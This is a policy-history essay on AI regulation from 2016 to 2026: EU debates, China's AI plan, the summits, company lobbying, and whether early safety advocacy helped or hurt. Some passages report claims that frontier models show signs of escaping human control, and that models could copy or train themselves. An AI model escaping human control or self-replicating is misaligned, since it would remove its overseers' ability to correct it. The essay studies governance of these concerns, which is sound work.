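In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter objecting to legal personality for robots. They thought the idea overrated what robots could do and would let manufacturers escape responsibility. They also argued that no existing model of legal personality fitted robots. Giving a robot the status of a human being would give it human rights, and the model used for companies didn't fit because a company has people behind it who make its decisions.

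Supporters could fairly say that legal personality is only a tool, and that a robot would not need feelings to have it, just as a company does not. But a robot has only the money that people give it. If the owner or manufacturer has to pay into a fund anyway, the victim can claim from the fund or an insurer, and making the robot a person adds nothing except a possible limit on what the people behind it owe. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

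The resolution belonged mainly to the European tradition of consumer protection and product liability. The safety campaign may have influenced Delvaux's draft, but her colleagues removed the passage that most resembled the campaign's arguments.

### Did China copy the Obama reports?

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017. Seven weeks later, *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (Allen and Kania, 2017) argued that the plan was so close to Obama's policies that its drafters might have had the White House reports on their desks. Both governments wanted long-term research funding, cooperation with companies, more trained people and work on AI's risks.

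In The New York Times' *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, Elsa Kania, who had helped to translate the plan, called the American documents "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. The article described the two sets of plans as "remarkably similar" and noted that both called for companies to share more data and technology.

The resemblance is weaker in the detail. The table compares the American reports with the text in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

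| Subject | Obama's reports | China's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Federal money where industry is unlikely to invest | State money to guide a much larger private investment |
| Industry | No targets for output | A core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030 |
| Defence | A common policy on autonomous weapons | Rapid exchange of technology between civilian and military users |
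| Public order | Checks on AI that helps to decide about individuals | AI that detects changes in public psychology and helps keep society stable |
| Regulation | Start from existing rules | The first AI laws and a system for assessing safety by 2025 |

The technical priorities also came from China. The State Council wanted breakthroughs in big-data, "swarm", "cross-media", hybrid and autonomous intelligence. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had recommended the same five fields in December 2016, though he called the second one "crowd" intelligence (Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*). Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) is better evidence, because it describes a meeting on 1 September 2016, six weeks before the White House published its first two reports. The experts there discussed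 a strategy for leading AI development by 2030, which the science ministry had already commissioned from the academy, and they were considering nearly the same fields.

China already had other plans by then. In April 2016 three ministries issued a five-year robotics plan, and in May the government published the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, traced the method back further, to a 2006 science plan that had also relied on large state projects and Chinese inventions. But he also found signs that Chinese officials used American strategy as a reference point. A book by Tencent, a large technology company, and a government research institute described the United States as the country with the most AI strategies and policy reports. Ding thought it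 reasonable to suppose that the Obama reports had partly inspired the plan, but warned that American observers might be assuming that others saw events as they did.

Another possible cause was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. Two professors who had advised on the plan called the win a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. Chinese military thinkers held a workshop the following month on what the match meant for command in war. In 2016 Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence" rose most sharply right after the match, though they also jumped when the first White House report came out.

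Both explanations rest on very few sources. Ding cited Allen and Kania for the similarity of the texts, and the Times quoted Kania again. For the effect of AlphaGo, Ding and Quartz both relied on one earlier Times article and the same two unnamed professors. The comparison also helped Allen and Kania criticise Trump for proposing to cut AI research at the National Science Foundation by 10 percent.

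The American reports came too late to be the original impetus for the plan, but they may have helped to broaden it. The academy's experts in September were discussing technical research, whereas the State Council's plan also covered jobs, standards, ethics and law, as Obama's advisers had. A cabinet planning for a whole economy might have added those subjects anyway. Domestic ambitions mattered most and the American example came second, with AlphaGo probably contributing at least as much to that example as the White House did.

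The safety campaign had less influence, and most of it appeared outside the plan. Pan mentioned Stephen Hawking's warnings but thought machines unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years. Tencent's book discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations", while other leaders of Chinese AI dismissed such talk. The State Council promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI and listed "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together, but its idea of safety also included political stability.

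American fears of losing an AI race to China began when the State Council published its plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Those fears may have been partly misplaced. Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and are not aiming for AGI, according to testimony to Congress published by Brookings (2026).

### The OECD principles

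Before the Takamatsu meeting, The Japan Times (2016) reported that Japan planned to involve the OECD. In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members and six other countries endorsed a set of AI principles. In *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit*, the Japanese computer scientist Sakamura traces these principles to Japan's proposal. He was writing for a summit in Japan and may have been inclined to emphasize its role, but the order of events supports his account.

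The OECD's principles combined what several governments already wanted. Under them, AI should respect human rights and privacy, its makers should be accountable, and it should be secure and safe throughout its life. Governments should fund research and train workers, much as Obama's advisers had recommended. The Trump administration could endorse all this because none of it was binding. In June the G20, including China and Russia, adopted principles taken from the OECD's.

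The subjects did not include superintelligence. Countries that disagreed about surveillance and free speech could all accept words like "human-centred", and nobody checked how each country applied them. The OECD's work did have one legal effect, because the EU later based its definition of an AI system largely on the OECD's.

### Bletchley Park

Britain's government changed its mind about long-term risk in a few months. On 29 March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, the government published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators and promote innovation. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. In June he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently called for a slower race to "God-like AI", to lead a government team with £100 million to spend on the safety of advanced models.

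Sunak then invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park, five years after the Lords had considered fears of catastrophic harm from AI a distraction from more mundane problems. On 1 November the United States, China, the EU and 26 other countries agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They promised to cooperate on the science of measuring such risks.

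The early AI safety campaign was well represented at the summit. The guest list included the Future of Life Institute, GovAI and RAND, and Sunak interviewed Musk on stage afterwards. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the communities most affected by AI had hardly any say. As in Washington, the critics thought a speculative danger was taking attention away from present ones.

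Sunak turned Hogarth's team into the AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind. It tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or break into computers. The United States, Japan and others set up their own institutes. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. This went beyond anything governments had agreed at Bletchley, but the companies would set and enforce the limits themselves.

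The British institute hired specialists whom an ordinary ministry could not have attracted, as Brundage and Bryson had recommended in 2016. But it had no legal right to see a model or stop its release. Safety advocacy mattered more in Britain in 2023 than in any other large country. Advocates could point to ChatGPT, and the prime minister was looking for a subject on which Britain could lead.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

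The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Like American sector regulation, the proposal sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few practices and imposed strict duties on high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants. It would mostly not have covered models with no particular purpose.

The Future of Life Institute began lobbying to close this gap that summer. For example, a small company might build a recruitment tool on a large model rented from an American laboratory. Under the proposal, the company would have to prove that the tool was safe and fair, although only the laboratory knew how it had trained the model and could correct it. In 2022 the French government, then chairing the talks between member states, proposed duties for general-purpose systems. ChatGPT was released months later, so it cannot have been the only reason for the change.

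The companies wanted the legal burden to stay with whoever used a model for a risky purpose. In a 2022 paper that Time later obtained, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023, the same month he asked the US Senate for licensing, Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act. He withdrew the threat within days. He could support rules for future models and oppose these rules for current ones without contradicting himself, but he was more receptive to regulation as a general idea than as a draft law.

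The most serious opposition came from inside the EU. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France, which had changed sides, now had a promising company of its own, Mistral, whose advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The three governments feared that rules would hold back European companies before they could compete.

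Negotiators reached a compromise in December. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Its developer must also:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
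- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft.

The preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The campaigners' main worry was now in a European law, seven years after the Parliament cut Delvaux's warning. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, names loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the largest models must consider. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

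Domestic causes best explain why Europe passed an AI law at all. Europe already regulated products and personal data strictly, and it wanted one set of rules for its whole market. Early safety advocacy had its clearest legal success in the law's chapter on general-purpose models, though ChatGPT's popularity made that chapter much harder to leave out. American policy mattered less, although the companies Europe was regulating were mostly American.

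### The change at Paris

France held the third summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned Europeans against excessive regulation.

About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It gave far less space to catastrophic risk than the Bletchley declaration had. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the statement did not deal adequately with national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to show that it would concentrate on crime and national security.

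The American example mattered a great deal here, but in the opposite direction from 2016. The Trump administration was now telling governments that feared falling behind that caution was a mistake. France also had its own companies to promote, and had resisted strict rules for their models before Trump won the 2024 election. India named its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit.

### The position in late 2026

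The EU has delayed part of its AI Act after companies complained that they could not tell which duties applied to them. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites a study of more than 100 AI systems in which 18 percent were classed as high-risk, 42 percent as low-risk, and 40 percent as unclear. An amendment in force since July 2026 postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The amendment also bans apps that make fake nude pictures of people, from 2 December 2026. The duties for general-purpose models, the part of the act that owes most to safety advocates, began to apply in August 2025, ahead of the high-risk duties that the Commission had wanted from the beginning.

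Britain still has no law on advanced models, although Labour promised one before it won the 2024 election. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

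Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wants international principles before a British law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. An agreement that includes China and the United States would be worth more than a British statute, but Britain could require laboratories in its territory, including DeepMind's, to accept independent checks without waiting for one. Burnham has also warned about AI that improves itself without human direction. Bostrom and Altman had a similar fear in 2015, and the events of 2026 have made the warning more persuasive than their arguments were then.

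China kept part of its 2017 promise. It had binding rules for several kinds of AI before 2025, including measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Those measures require providers to monitor what their systems produce and to respect "Core Socialist Values", so they are at least as much about censorship as about accidents. The State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then stopped listing it. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

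The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Carnegie's Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay treats the danger as much closer than Pan's 60 years. Recent models may have persuaded Chinese officials more than Western campaigners did. Control of information and industry remains the main domestic reason for regulation.

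The United States and China, the two governments that could do most about an AI race, have started to discuss it. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

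## Did the early advocacy help or harm the case for regulation?

By late 2026 governments in London, Beijing and Washington were discussing how to keep people in control of AI, as campaigners had wanted since 2014. But some critics think the campaigners did more harm than good. They argue that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, and that company leaders wanted rules that would protect their own firms. They also say the warnings inspired new laboratories that sped up the AI race, and that advocates lost credibility by raising the alarm too early.

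### Attention to present harms

The distraction charge assumes that officials can deal with only a few things at a time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the computer scientist who had called the focus on catastrophe speculative, gave the best version of this argument in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He described a feeling that "we get one shot" before Congress stops paying attention to a technology. If legislators used that chance on superintelligence, they would not get to software that discriminates against job applicants. A spokesman for RAND replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. But Venkatasubramanian was worried about Congress, which has much less time for AI than analysts do.

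*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes this charge, arguing that fear of AI may not have created the excitement about it, because ChatGPT could have produced both. But the paper concedes that talk of extinction could distract people if it is very abstract and the speaker also plays down current harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT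 rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the items would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

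| Rating | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

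This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias, but it is much weaker evidence about legislators. A committee that holds a hearing on one subject has less time for the other, a limit that survey respondents don't face. Legislators also hear from lobbyists and funded experts for months, whereas the participants read five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

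Government documents give only limited support to the charge that the extinction debate drew attention away from present harms. Biden's 2023 order dealt with discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs as well as the largest models, and the EU's AI Act covers both kinds of harm. MIT's *AI Governance Map* used a language model to assess about 1,000 documents, most of them proposals from the US government. It found that privacy and transparency were among the most widely covered subjects, while environmental harm and the concentration of power were among the least. The documents therefore neglected some present harms, but not present harms in general. Nobody knows, though, what officials would have written without the extinction debate. The charge fits the Bletchley summit best, since its agenda was short and critics complained at the time that it left out present harms.

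Even if attention did shift from other problems to existential risk, that was a loss only if existential risk deserved it less. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes one of the main arguments for existential risk, that capable machines would tend to seek power, and argues that so much interest from policymakers requires an equally strong case. Someone who finds the power-seeking argument convincing will think the attention was overdue.

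### What the companies did once rules were on offer

Altman and Musk called for regulation before either of them ran an AI laboratory. Their companies' later conduct can therefore show whether they still wanted rules once those rules would apply to them, but not what they wanted in 2015.

OpenAI's record in Europe looks bad. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission documents to reconstruct what the company asked for in 2022. It wanted officials to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or pictures could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions. The amendment was not in the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023, a month after Altman asked the US Senate for licensing. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights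 group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal.

The company behaved similarly over California's SB 1047. In a letter to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued for federal rules instead, because the bill affected national security and states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. These arguments were reasonable, and OpenAI cited the opposition of Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, who also wrote to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). But the three federal bills that OpenAI said it supported would have backed the AI Safety Institute, given researchers access to computers and paid for education. None would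 have imposed duties on OpenAI like those in SB 1047. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

The self-interest charge has two versions. The first is that Altman wanted licences to keep competitors out. The best evidence for that kind of motive is an email he sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, which Willison (2026) reproduces from the trial exhibits. Altman proposed releasing a small model that anyone could run, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". He was clearly thinking about how to hold back rivals, but with a free product rather than a law. The second version is that OpenAI supported regulation in general but resisted specific proposals, and the evidence for this is much stronger.

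Musk's record is harder to interpret. In August 2024 he called SB 1047 a "tough call" but said California should probably pass it, and added that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years (Fortune (2024)), though his best-known early call for oversight was then less than ten years old. The bill would have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing, but it would also have applied to his own company, xAI, once its models were large enough. Unlike Altman, he therefore supported a rule that would probably have burdened his own company.

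In April 2026, however, xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. It argued that the law would force developers to build the state's opinions into their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Musk could consistently support rules against catastrophe and oppose rules against bias, but critics who call catastrophic risk a distraction would expect that combination from a technology company. OpenAI took the reverse position in its letter on SB 1047, suggesting that states deal with deepfakes and bias in hiring instead.

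Lobbying records add some detail. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from federal disclosures.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $380,000 over the year | At least $50,000 in the third quarter |
| January to June 2026 | $2.22 million | $3.53 million |
| July to September 2026 | $1.53 million | $2.11 million |

The 2023 figures are from PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). The 2026 figures are from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). For comparison, Meta spent $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that companies don't have to say whether they support or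 oppose the bills they list in their disclosures. OpenAI listed safety oversight and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information, but its disclosure doesn't show what kind of oversight it wanted.

Election spending is more informative because the groups involved state their aims. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, which wants a single, light national framework and had raised $125 million. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Brockman gave the money personally, so it is not proof of OpenAI's policy. But he had appeared before the Senate in 2016 and asked the government to monitor the whole field, and ten years later he was helping to fund a campaign against strict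 rules.

Public First's budget shows that some money supports AI regulation, although Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that all of it is on the side of no regulation. Anthropic has asked for rules that would bind it and paid to elect people who might pass them. Its critics suspect that it expects to do better under such rules than its competitors, and they may be right. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had also worked to keep SB 1047 from becoming too burdensome before Newsom vetoed the bill.

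### Did the warnings speed up the race?

In February 2023 Altman wrote in a post that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reprinted in Smoking Robot, 2023). Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute and spent two decades warning that AGI would probably kill everyone. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and playing a "critical" part in the decision to start OpenAI.

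The argument that the campaign made things worse runs through four steps.

1. Warnings that AGI would be the most powerful technology in history persuaded some founders and investors that it was possible and worth building.
2. People who believed this did not trust whoever was ahead. In Windows Central, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo traces OpenAI to its founders' distrust of Demis Hassabis, and Anthropic to a later split within OpenAI.
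3. Donors and researchers who cared about safety helped the new laboratories. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI bought it a seat on the board, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic.
4. The laboratories showed everyone else what worked. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, argues that safety-minded researchers were among the first to find that language models improve predictably with size, which made it much less of a gamble to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one.

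Altman was needling a critic who accused OpenAI of endangering the world, and it suited him to suggest that the man had helped create the company. But his account fits his own emails from 2015, in which fear of Google was a reason to build a competitor.

The usual reply is that all this would have happened anyway. Large companies were already competing for AI researchers in 2014, computing power was getting cheaper, and the transformer came from Google. Henryaj grants that nobody knows what would have happened without the safety-minded researchers. In the forum discussion *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defended the OpenAI grant as probably Open Philanthropy's best, since its purpose was to influence the lab rather than to speed up research.

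The reply is convincing that powerful AI would have arrived anyway, but less convincing about the timing. By 2021 Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could hold a fluent conversation, but had not released it to the public. ChatGPT's success pushed Google to hurry. If OpenAI brought the race forward by even a year or two, that matters by the campaigners' own standards, because Amodei argued in September 2026 that an extra year or two could help a lot.

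*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from the University of Chicago, describes a mathematical model that shows how people who feared a race could rationally join it. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so the company may as well try to win, even if it expects AGI to do more harm than good on average. In the same model, a company that credibly commits to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too. OpenAI promised not to join a race to the bottom on safety, but its competitors had no way to verify that promise.

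The faster race both hurt and helped the case for regulation. It gave officials less time to prepare and made the industry expensive to restrain. By July 2026, roughly 40 percent of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the laboratories also produced the systems that finally made legislators take the subject seriously.

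### The cost of being early

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who hear too many false alarms stop listening. If this happened to the campaigners, we would expect officials to have trusted them less in 2023 than in 2016.

Most of the evidence suggests that the early advocacy helped. In 2016 the White House acknowledged fears about AI but gave them little weight, and Senator Cruz joked about Skynet. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked in the Biden White House, testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, especially through biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". By then the question of whether AI could cause human extinction had reached Downing Street, the White House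 and the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*.

The campaigners may have kept their credibility partly because they had seldom said the danger was imminent. In 2015 Altman and the researchers in Puerto Rico had mostly talked in terms of decades, so critics had no missed deadline to hold against them. Romney was also listening to a former official from an established think tank, not to Musk, so some of his trust was in the think tank.

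A few quotations can't settle the question, though. Officials who had lost interest would not necessarily have said so, and the officials of 2023 were mostly different people from those of 2016. Not everyone was persuaded, either. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and thought they must not distract policymakers, although it could not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

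The campaigners had less success with the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for AI campaign groups, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced lasting activism. People became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. This looks more like a poor choice of message than a loss of credibility, since people can believe a warning without wanting to think about it.

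Some officials may have believed the campaigners' warning that AI would be powerful, but not that it would be dangerous. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Bessent took AI as seriously as the campaigners did but drew the opposite conclusion. A warning that AI will be immensely powerful also gives governments a reason to want it first, and this may have hurt the case for regulation more than any false alarm.

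### How could anyone tell whether advocacy changed policy?

All four charges assume that the advocates had some influence. The rival account is that ChatGPT prompted governments to act. Campaigners spent eight years warning governments and got almost no binding rules. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Biden had signed his order and Sunak had held his summit. The politics of 2026 also fit this account. Voters grew more uneasy amid AI-enabled hacks and a backlash against data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and by election day two-thirds of them expected AI to do society more harm than good.

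But ChatGPT explains why governments acted in 2023 better than it explains what they did. Someone who had only used a chatbot might have asked for rules on cheating in schools or false information. They would have been less likely to ask for a reporting requirement based on computing power, or a government institute that tests whether models can help make biological weapons. Organisations that had studied those dangers for years had proposals ready.

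Dated documents could show whether officials drew on the early advocacy. Perrigo's article is a good model, because he had the record of a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI's written requests from that September, and the text that Parliament approved the following June. The documents show that OpenAI got what it wanted, but they don't show that its requests were the reason, because Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems.

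A similar test could show whether the safety advocates had influence. On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of a network of policy groups, and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley put forward a framework that included licences. If early drafts repeated unusual details from Alstott's plan, that would be strong evidence of influence. Otherwise, the senators might have taken the idea from Altman's testimony in May, or thought of it themselves.

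Anything officials wrote before November 2022 is especially useful for judging the effect of early advocacy, since ChatGPT can't have caused it. The best example is France's 2022 proposal for duties on general-purpose AI, which followed lobbying by the Future of Life Institute. Notes from the French government could show whether the institute persuaded it or only agreed with it.

Comparing countries is another way to separate the two causes. ChatGPT became famous almost everywhere at about the same time, but safety advocates were concentrated in a few places, above all Britain and the United States. Suppose that in a country with many advocates, the share of official documents on AI that mention loss of control rose from 2 percent before ChatGPT to 12 percent after it, while in a country with few advocates it rose from 1 percent to 7 percent. These numbers are invented. The increases are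 10 and 6 percentage points, so the estimated effect of having more advocates is

(12 − 2) − (7 − 1) = 4 percentage points.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Governments copy one another, as they did after Bletchley, which would make the effect look too small. But advocates tend to work where officials are already receptive, which would make it look too large. The method also measures only what advocates added after ChatGPT's release. Britain's two leading institutes on existential risk already existed in 2018, but Parliament still regarded the subject as marginal, so advocates seem to have achieved little there before they had a visible product to point to.

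Some of the data already exist. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted mentions of AI and machine learning in three legislatures. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, mentions were still rising in the US Congress and the British Parliament but fell in the Canadian Parliament. The count does not separate fear of AI from enthusiasm for it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) collected speeches about AI and work from 33 parliaments, with the date, speaker and party of each, but its records begin in 2023. Researchers could extend such a collection back to 2014 and mark every speech that mentions losing control of AI.

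Election results are a much worse guide. In the 2026 midterms, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, the group against strict rules. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate does not show that it was more effective. Public First's winners included Wiener, but the Democrats did so well that November that some of its candidates would probably have won without its help.
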